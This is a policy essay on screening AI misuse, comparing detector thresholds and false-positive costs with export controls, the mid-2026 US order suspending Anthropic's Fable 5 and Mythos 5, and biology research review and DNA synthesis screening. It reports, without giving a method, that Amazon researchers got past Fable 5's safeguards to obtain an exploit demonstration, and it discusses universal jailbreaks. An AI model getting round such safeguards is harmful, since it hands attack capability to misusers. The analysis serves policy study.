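Anderljung and Hazell suggest keeping the details of detection secret, as tax authorities do. But then honest users cannot tell what has happened to their requests. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had decided to make some of Fable 5's safeguards visible to users and had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The company also warned that false positives might increase as it adjusted its classifiers to new threats.

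A misuser who meets a refusal may switch to another model. After researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and obtained a demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw, Anthropic gave the same task to several other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all of them, including much weaker ones, could produce the demonstration. Blocking that request on Fable 5 alone would hardly have hindered an attacker. In the worked example, the product drops below 1 if fewer than about one in 47 of the misusers stopped by the detector give up rather than switch. But honest users can also switch, so a false flag harms them less.

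### Choosing a threshold for each response

Most detectors produce a score, and the supplier chooses the threshold at which to act. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also wrongly flags more users.

Choosing the threshold with the highest Misuse-Use Tradeoff would be a mistake. In the example, an independent second check raises the ratio from 47 to about 4,500 but makes the overall result worse. It spares about 99,000 legitimate sessions, worth one unit each, but lets through nearly five more misuses, which do 237,500 units of harm. The ratio can show whether screening is better than doing nothing, but not how strict it should be.

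A better rule looks at what a response would do in a particular case. Let *p* be the probability that the session is a misuse, *H* the harm that the response would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost to the user if it isn't. The supplier should respond when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

The table applies this rule to four responses. The costs and harms are invented and are again in units of one average session. A ban prevents a repeat attempt by someone whose session the supplier has already stopped, and a police report prevents an attempt by other means.

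| Response | Cost to an honest user | Harm prevented if it is a misuse | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a log entry | 0.001 | 500 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Stop the session | 1 | 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Ban the account | 1,000 | 50,000 | 2% |
| Report to the police | 20,000 | 50,000 | 29% |

On these numbers, the supplier should log every session, because even the base rate of 1 in 100,000 exceeds the threshold for logging. One flag raises the probability of misuse to about 1 in 1,054, which is enough to stop a session but far too little for a ban. Flags from two independent checks raise it to 8%, which is enough for a ban but not a police report. If the misuse were milder, such as spam, and stopping it prevented only 500 units of harm, a single flag would no longer justify stopping the session.

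Companies already use mild responses when they have little evidence of misuse. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built to block help with weapons of mass destruction, the first classifier only passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one, so it can flag many of them. In one version it passed on about 10% of traffic, while the final system flagged 0.05%. Flagged biology requests to Fable 5 go to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer. GPT-6 Astra can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

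Heavier responses usually involve people. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent (2025) describes an automated monitor that blocks unsafe biology content. The company tuned it to catch as much as possible, even though it would sometimes block safe uses. To decide on bans, OpenAI combines automated systems with review by experts on biological threats, and it may notify the police in extreme cases.

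Human review takes a lot of time when misuse is rare. Spending ten minutes on each of the 100,094 flags in the example would take almost 17,000 hours. Reviewers may also misjudge what a flag means, because people tend to neglect base rates. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard illustration of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. Reviewers who trust the detector too much will punish innocent users. Seeing a thousand false flags in a row may also lead a reviewer to stop looking carefully.

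False positives also accumulate for frequent users. With a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors across sessions, an honest person who runs 100 sessions has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. A supplier that banned people at the first flag would soon lose most of its frequent users.

Published ban figures are a poor guide to how often bans are mistaken. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. Roughly one appeal in nine succeeded, but most banned users never appealed, and some of them may have been innocent. The ban total also covers much more than misuse, since Anthropic bans accounts for reasons such as signing up from an unsupported location.

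## Restricting the ability: lessons from export control

A supplier that removes an ability from everybody blocks legitimate users as well as attackers. Governments have spent decades trying to be more selective about products with both civil and military uses, mainly through export controls, which rely on control lists and end-use controls. A control list describes products, usually with a technical threshold above which a sale abroad may need a licence. An end-use control depends on who the buyer is or what they will do with the product, and it can apply to unlisted products.

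A control list is the closest thing in law to screening an ability, while an end-use control is closer to screening a purpose or a user.

### How the two instruments work

In the United States, both instruments are part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Each entry on the Commerce Control List describes an item by its features and gives the reasons for controlling it. Those reasons and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence. Many entries come from international agreements, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods. Most consumer products fall below every threshold, so companies can usually ship them without a licence.

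Part 744 of the regulations contains the end-use controls. Even an ordinary, unlisted product needs a licence if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it to make, for example, chemical or biological weapons. "Knowledge" includes being aware that such use is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company has deliberately avoided the facts.

BIS publishes a list of "red flags" that should make an exporter suspicious. Examples include a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers, a customer who turns down routine installation and training, and a customer who offers cash for something so expensive that buyers normally finance it. An exporter who notices a red flag has to resolve it before shipping. If there are no red flags, the exporter generally has no duty to check what the customer says.

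This division of effort makes sense for specialised goods, because most red flags are mismatches between the buyer and the product. A general-purpose agent suits every buyer, so mismatches are rare, and neither the caterer nor the attacker would raise a red flag.

The Entity List, also in Part 744, names companies, organisations and people who need special scrutiny, and selling to them usually requires a licence. A listed company can get around this by buying through another company it owns. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions to firms at least half-owned by listed ones, but then suspended the change for a year (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025). The list also needs constant upkeep, but S&P Global (2026) reported in July that BIS had added nobody since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

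BIS can also remove any doubt about what an exporter knows by privately notifying the company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing public rules.

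Export controls exempt some products because a licence requirement can hardly keep them from a foreign buyer who can download them or buy them in a shop. The US regulations do not cover most software and information that anyone can obtain and freely share. The Wassenaar lists similarly exempt most software that shops sell to anyone and that buyers can install without much help, and a separate note relaxes the controls on mass-market encryption. Free speech is another reason for exempting published material.

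### Satellite navigation

Navigation is one of the few benign capabilities with a long record of export control. The US control list covers satellite-navigation receivers that are designed for aircraft or other flying vehicles and can give a position at speeds above 600 metres per second. This limit comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among countries that make missile technology. An older US munitions rule covered receivers that worked above 60,000 feet and at 1,000 knots or more.

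The speed limit has almost no effect on ordinary users. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres per second, whereas a long-range ballistic missile reaches several thousand. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, the limit has a high Targetedness Ratio, because it removes much of the receiver's value to a missile builder and hardly any of its value to a driver. It has caused a few false positives, because some manufacturers programmed their receivers to shut down above either the old height limit or the old speed limit, though the rule required this only when both were exceeded, and people who fly high-altitude balloons have lost track of their balloons' position.

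But the threshold is useful only against fast weapons. It can't distinguish an attacker in a van from any other driver. Many cruise missiles fly no faster than an airliner, so the rules also cover receivers that are designed for missiles or have certain military features, such as antennas that resist jamming.

The United States also made GPS less accurate for all civilians. Under a policy called Selective Availability, it added errors to the civil signal that could shift a reported position by as much as 100 metres. Military receivers could remove the errors. On 1 May 2000, President Clinton announced that the United States would stop adding them at midnight, making civil GPS up to ten times more accurate.

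By the time Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals, the policy was doing little good. A ground station that knows its own position can measure the error in the signal and broadcast a correction. The US Coast Guard ran a network of such stations for ships, so one part of the government was cancelling the work of another. The military had itself switched the degradation off during the Gulf War because many of its troops were using civilian receivers. Clinton's announcement emphasised the benefits to emergency services and business, and said that the United States had shown it could deny GPS to an adversary in a particular region. Like no-fly limits in drones, regional denial restricts a place instead of a product, so people elsewhere keep the full service.

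### Encryption

The export threshold for encryption was as precise as the one for receivers but worked far less well. Until 1996 the United States treated most encryption software as a munition. Companies could readily export mass-market products only with short keys, typically 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit one.

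The government relaxed the rules in stages:

- In November 1996 Executive Order 13026 moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department. Under the rules that followed, companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain users' keys.
- In December 1998 Commerce dropped that condition for 56-bit products, though it still reviewed them first.
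- In January 2000 it allowed exports of any key length to non-government customers in most countries after a technical review. Anyone could post source code online after notifying the government.
- In October 2000 it removed most of the remaining restrictions on sales to the European Union and eight other countries.

Sales to embargoed countries remained restricted, and some reviews and reporting duties continued.

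Key length was easy to measure, but it did not separate harmful users from ordinary ones. A bank wants strong encryption for the same reason a spy does. As computers improved, the permitted products also stopped being secure. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

Foreign buyers also had other suppliers. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. According to the 1996 order, exports could harm national security even if comparable products were available abroad. That is possible, since a widely used American product might spread strong encryption faster than an obscure foreign one. But the argument became weaker as the number of foreign products grew.

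Software was also easy to copy. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before closing the case without charges. Supporters later printed the program's source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

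The government had reason to worry, since strong encryption does hinder police and intelligence agencies. But the controls did harm that outlasted them. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade encryption that the United States had required for foreigners. They also found that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it, which put Americans at risk too.

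### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar countries added controls aimed at companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software" as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that either extracts or alters data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The controls covered the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

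The drafters had tried to protect ordinary security work, but the definition describes a technique that defenders also use. Someone who discovers a flaw often writes a small program that exploits it, to prove to the manufacturer that the flaw is real. When BIS proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, it received about 260 comments, many from security companies and researchers. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Its engineers would have needed permission to discuss some flaws with foreign colleagues in the same office, because US law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export.

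The proposal never took effect, but the uncertainty still caused some harm. Hewlett-Packard withdrew that year from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers win prizes for revealing flaws in phones, because it found the export rules there too complicated.

The controls had some of their intended effect in Italy, which had already adopted them. Leaked documents showed that the Italian company Hacking Team had sold spyware to governments with poor human rights records. In 2016 the authorities revoked its general export licence, so it needed separate permission for sales outside the European Union. They could do this because Hacking Team was a single identifiable company that sold a finished product to governments.

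In December 2017, the Wassenaar countries exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, and narrowed the entry's control on operating tools to those for "command and control" of intrusion software. A US rule followed in October 2021 and took effect the next March. It allows exports of these tools to most countries without a licence, with tighter limits on exports to certain governments. This licence exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without permission from its owner, operator or administrator.

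After eight years of argument, a control on a technique had become largely a control on buyers and unauthorised use. In November 2021 the United States also added the Israeli spyware company NSO Group to the Entity List, which restricted its purchases of American technology without restricting anyone else's research.

### Testing the ordinary abilities of agents

These cases suggest that controlling an ability works best when a threshold separates harmful from ordinary use, few suppliers exist, and the product is hard to copy. Fast receivers met the first of these conditions well. Encryption met none of them. Spyware companies were few enough to license, but the techniques they used were widespread and easy to copy.

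The useful threshold for controlling navigation is in the receiver, and route planning has no equivalent threshold. Navigation also has many suppliers. The United States, Russia, the European Union and China each run a global satellite system, and anyone can download OpenStreetMap, a free map maintained by volunteers. A phone can use it to plan routes offline.

Planning is even harder to control, because it has no obvious unit of measurement. Driving a van into a crowd takes far fewer steps than organising a wedding, so a limit on the number of steps in a plan would block the wedding first. Any capable language model can plan either one, and so can a person with a notebook. A plan is also just text, so one person can write it and send it to many others.

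Tool use comes closest to meeting the conditions. A supplier can count how many forms an agent submits or how many networks it scans, and set a limit. It can also treat a specialised tool, such as one that writes working exploits, differently from a web browser. The few companies that supply the strongest agents run them on their own servers, so they can withdraw a tool at any time. A developer loses this control if it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

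A restriction on tool use might therefore work against mass fraud or advanced hacking, but not against an attack with one rented van.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to the use of an AI model for the first time. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

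On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

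#### The legal basis

The letter was an "is informed" notice. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines its two main legal grounds. One was a section of Part 744 on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China. The other was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Yet the order applied to nearly all foreigners except lawful US residents, whatever they wanted the models for, and the letter identified no military-intelligence use. Commerce had used an end-use control to restrict the ability itself, without the technical threshold a control list would normally have.

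Using a model also probably does not count as exporting it. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, the design or the source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

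Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But Harvard Law Review points out that people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a finished program's source code, and the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a release.

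The argument for controlling the answers is stronger. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggests that an answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. An article in Just Security notes that an adversary who wants code for a missile guidance system may need only the public interface. Lutnick's letter, however, named the models and did not mention particular answers. To justify blocking every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous ones.

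In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology, which suggests that the existing rules did not clearly cover it. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order.

#### The security case

The government did not give its reasons in the letter. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, later said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks said the result amounted to a working cyber weapon, and that officials resorted to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was Amazon, whose researchers had found the method. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks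 of spreading the model, and "wasn't based on a phone call".

Amazon's example was weak evidence of danger, since much less capable models could reproduce it, but the government also had a more general reason to worry. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Because Fable 5 is the same model underneath, only its safeguards keep that ability from the public. Anthropic also expected someone to eventually find a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks. If officials had waited for proof of one, they might have acted too late. Even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is highly critical of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

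#### The criticism

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the evidence did not justify the directive. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow method, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases of advanced models. Other models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the directive did not stop foreigners from using that model.

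In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the missing standard. Their questions included whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them all the same way, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction removed. A control list settles such questions in advance, since a manufacturer can measure its receiver to find out whether it needs a licence.

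The order also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes. Rozenshtein warned that controlling the weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

Other critics suspected political motives. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a "supply chain risk", and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. Kessler confirmed that the order had not gone through the multi-department review that licence applications receive, and said that the law did not require one. Skipping that review makes an "is informed" letter fast, which is valuable in an emergency, but removes a check on mistakes and favouritism. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* quotes one critic,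 Phillips-Robins, as saying that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products".

#### Restoration and later developments

On 26 June Commerce allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. According to the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and Lutnick had found the safeguards appropriate. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

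By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards.

The effects spread to Anthropic's competitors. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with the government before release, and said that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress argues that the threat of another export order makes the scheme voluntary in name only. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the action against Anthropic the mandatory approval system that the executive order had disclaimed.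 Kessler came close to confirming this in July, when he told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the scheme.

The administration reportedly completed the details of the scheme in August but did not publish them. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still secret in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare analysis, lists basic points that remained unclear, including which models it covers and whether companies may share models with other governments. Anthropic had by then warned potential investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business (Business Standard, 2026, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*).

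In November BIS returned to controlling hardware. A rule that took effect on the 19th requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly equal to 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work between buildings.

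The same rule formally removed model weights from the control list. The Biden administration had added the weights of certain advanced closed models in January 2025, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the measure.

Chips meet the conditions for successful control much better than a model's answers do. Few companies can make them, nobody can copy them by downloading a file, and an exporter can calculate whether a data centre exceeds the limit. However, the limit applies to how much computing power a foreign company gets, not to what anyone does with an agent. Planning one van journey takes a tiny fraction of that power, and the attacker may live in the same city as the target.

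## Reviewing the purpose: lessons from dual-use research policy

Export controls cover existing products that can be measured, but in biology the danger often lies in an experiment that a well-meaning scientist has proposed and nobody has done yet. Over the past two decades, the United States has built a system for reviewing such work in advance. Reviewers consider the scientist's stated purpose, but they mainly ask what harm the results could do if they escaped from the laboratory or someone misused them.

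### From seven experiments to a funding ban

In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, published what became known as the Fink report. It listed seven kinds of experiment that informed scientists should discuss before anyone carried them out or published them. These were experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
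- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn a pathogen or toxin into a weapon.

The committee wanted universities' existing biosafety committees to do much of the reviewing, with advice from a new national board. The government created that board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, but for years it did not require scientists to submit dual-use experiments for review.

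In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic naturally. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid for both projects.

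In December 2011 the advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details of the methods. The next month flu researchers voluntarily stopped this kind of work, and according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the halt lasted until early 2013. A World Health Organization meeting concluded that giving the details only to people who needed them would be impractical. In March 2012 the board saw revised manuscripts and changed its mind, and both papers appeared in full. The Dutch government had also made Fouchier apply for an export licence before publishing.

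The board had become involved only after the experiments were finished, when little except publication could still be controlled. In March 2012 the government introduced a policy that moved the review earlier. It covered federally funded work with 15 pathogens and toxins that might produce any of seven dangerous outcomes. A companion policy in 2014 required universities to set up committees to review this work.

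In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The pause affected 21 projects, though NIH later exempted 10 of them. It ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such proposals before funding them. Reviewers had to consider, among other things, whether researchers could answer the same question with a safer method.

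The 2017 framework applied only to pathogens likely both to spread widely and to cause severe disease in people. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that critics of risky research saw Covid-19 as a reason to oversee more viruses, since it had caused a pandemic while killing only a tiny fraction of the people it infected.

A May 2024 policy widened the review. According to NIH, it covered every pathogen and toxin on the government's list of "select agents", which already required special security, and many others that require high-containment laboratories. The policy was still narrower than an earlier proposal, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* article posted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

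This policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement within 120 days. In the meantime, it suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a pathogen more dangerous by giving it new or stronger abilities. Two days later, NIH stopped accepting applications for such research, as its *Implementation Update* announced.

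The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Earlier policies mostly required extra review of dangerous work, but this one bans federal funding for the most dangerous kind. It also bans funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern" or by foreign institutions and people of concern, a restriction that resembles the Entity List in export control. According to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), the trigger for review is now the potential consequences of the research rather than a limited list of pathogens.

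The policy is in force, but the government has been slow to implement it. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects paused until the agency sets its own requirements. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, a deadline that passed on 17 November, while another gives them 180 days. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes through 16 November, still shows the NIH guidance as pending.

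### How one project goes through review

Suppose a university team wants to study how tuberculosis becomes resistant to a particular drug, and the experiment might create a more resistant strain. Under the July policy, the review would go as follows:

1. The lead scientist compares the plan with seven outcomes and states in writing whether it could produce any of them.
2. If it could, the scientist and a university committee of at least five experts write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. A designated university official certifies that the application is accurate.
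3. The funding agency checks the scientist's answer and looks for dangers that the university missed. If it is considering paying for the project, it asks for a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks.
4. A national review board, which includes specialists in medicine, ethics and law enforcement, judges whether the project falls into the banned category. It should normally give its recommendation within 90 days.
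5. The agency decides whether to fund the project and on what conditions. It can require changes to the experiments, stronger cybersecurity, limits on who enters the laboratory, or a warning to journals before the team submits a paper.
6. The university committee checks the project at least once a year. If the work turns out to be of the banned kind, the team must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours.

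Scientists who fail to recognise and report banned work can lose their funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and so can their university. The board may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work raises no concern.

The seven outcomes have hardly changed since 2012. Five of them roughly cover the Fink committee's list, and the other two are making a population more susceptible to a disease and recreating an extinct pathogen. But the policy now covers any microbe or toxin that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment, rather than the 15 pathogens and toxins listed in 2012. To avoid covering nearly all of microbiology, it also requires that the work be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". Experts must see a "non-trivial likelihood" of the outcome, so one they consider possible but highly unlikely does not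 count.

Reviewers can weigh a project's benefits when they classify it. But once they place it in the banned category, the government won't fund it, however useful it might be.

Under the older rules, the health department's reviewers provided the highest level of review, and they examined only a handful of projects in the first five years of the 2017 framework. The 2025 order had a much larger effect. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects were on hold after 2025 and that about half concerned tuberculosis.

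### Complaints from both sides

Many scientists find the rules too vague. After the 2025 order, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarised worries that loose wording could stop low-risk studies with large potential benefits. The tuberculosis projects suggest these worries were reasonable, since tuberculosis usually spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks agencies could apply the July policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall told the same reporters that the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

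The federal policy on high-risk life sciences research sets a single standard, but the standard isn't very clear. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from ASPR, the federal agency for health emergencies, calls the policy "a single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. Yet the policy's definition of "significant negative societal consequences" begins with an event that has "a substantially negative outcome", which only restates the phrase. The definition then gives useful examples, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and the agencies' guidance could add more.

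A better defence of broad wording is that a list of named pathogens misses any dangerous organism that nobody has added. Scientists can easily tell whether a list covers their work, though, so whoever writes the rule has to choose between one that is easy to follow and one that covers unforeseen dangers.

Critics also complain that review takes too long. Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that policy seldom moves as fast as science, and argued for flexible oversight. A 90-day review is tolerable for a project that will run for years, and the board can review urgent work within 30 days. The suspension has caused a far longer delay, with some scientists waiting more than a year to learn which rules will apply to them. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argues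 that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of banning research that helps doctors detect and treat disease.

Other critics consider the system too weak. In 2022 researchers at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the Covid-19 virus. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*, the university said the work fell outside the federal rules because the government had not funded it. Lipsitch gave the 2024 policy an A minus, but told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he was disappointed by how little detail the public would get about risky projects. Scientists also make the first judgment about their own proposals, which is an obvious conflict of interest.

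The July policy partly meets these objections. The audits give scientists a reason to answer honestly, and the board must publish a yearly report on its recommendations. Universities that take federal money for life sciences must also look for and report dangerous work that others fund. But the policy only encourages laboratories without federal funding to follow similar procedures. The government acknowledges that stopping dangerous research at all US organisations would take further legislation.

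### Checking the order and the customer

A malicious scientist could lie on the forms or never apply for a grant, but DNA synthesis screening offers a second chance to detect them. Biologists who need a particular piece of DNA usually send its sequence to a company that makes and ships it. The company can compare the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and it can also check the customer.

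*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces nucleic acid screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals. By the mid-2000s, private groups had written screening software that companies could use voluntarily.

Comparing sequences is difficult because dangerous and harmless organisms share many genes. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 US framework defines a stretch of DNA as a "sequence of concern" if its best match is a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless the identical sequence also occurs in an unregulated organism. This exception prevents many false positives.

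A match doesn't necessarily mean the company should refuse the order, since vaccine researchers also need the genes of dangerous viruses. Federal guidance from 2023, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, therefore recommends that suppliers keep records and verify the legitimacy of anyone who receives a sequence of concern. The company might send a virologist at a known institute an order that it would refuse to send to a stranger's home.

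The two checks draw on different evidence, so the company learns far more from them than it would from checking the sequence twice. Researchers have found that some suppliers still fill orders they should have stopped.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter national policy to replace the 2024 framework. Once it applies, anyone who spends federal life sciences funding on synthetic DNA or RNA must buy from approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that, to qualify, suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that suppliers mostly vouched for their own screening under the older system, but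 the National Institute of Standards and Technology will now verify the screening services.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A machine must not run a job unless a verified screening service has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIH has told its grant holders that by 13 July 2027 they must buy DNA only from approved suppliers, and that by 11 October the same will apply to synthesisers. Harvard Medical School lists the older requirements as in effect until then.

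No federal law yet requires every US gene synthesis supplier to screen. A company that sells only to private customers can skip the expense and undercut competitors that screen. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar have introduced a bill that would cover all companies selling to US customers and include audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In June 2026, biologists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*.

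Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory in the European Union if the European Parliament and national governments agreed to it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that US requirements could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to keep American customers.

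Screening may deter attackers even if it isn't universal. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a 2030 goal of having more than 80% of suppliers check both orders and customers. It also aims to keep attackers uncertain about which companies would let an order through, while keeping DNA cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy.

### What would work for agents

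Research review would be a poor way to screen the caterer who wants a van and a route. The caterer hasn't written a proposal for a university committee to read and has no grant that a funder could threaten to withdraw. The likely result of the task, a van arriving near a crowd, isn't on any list of dangerous outcomes.

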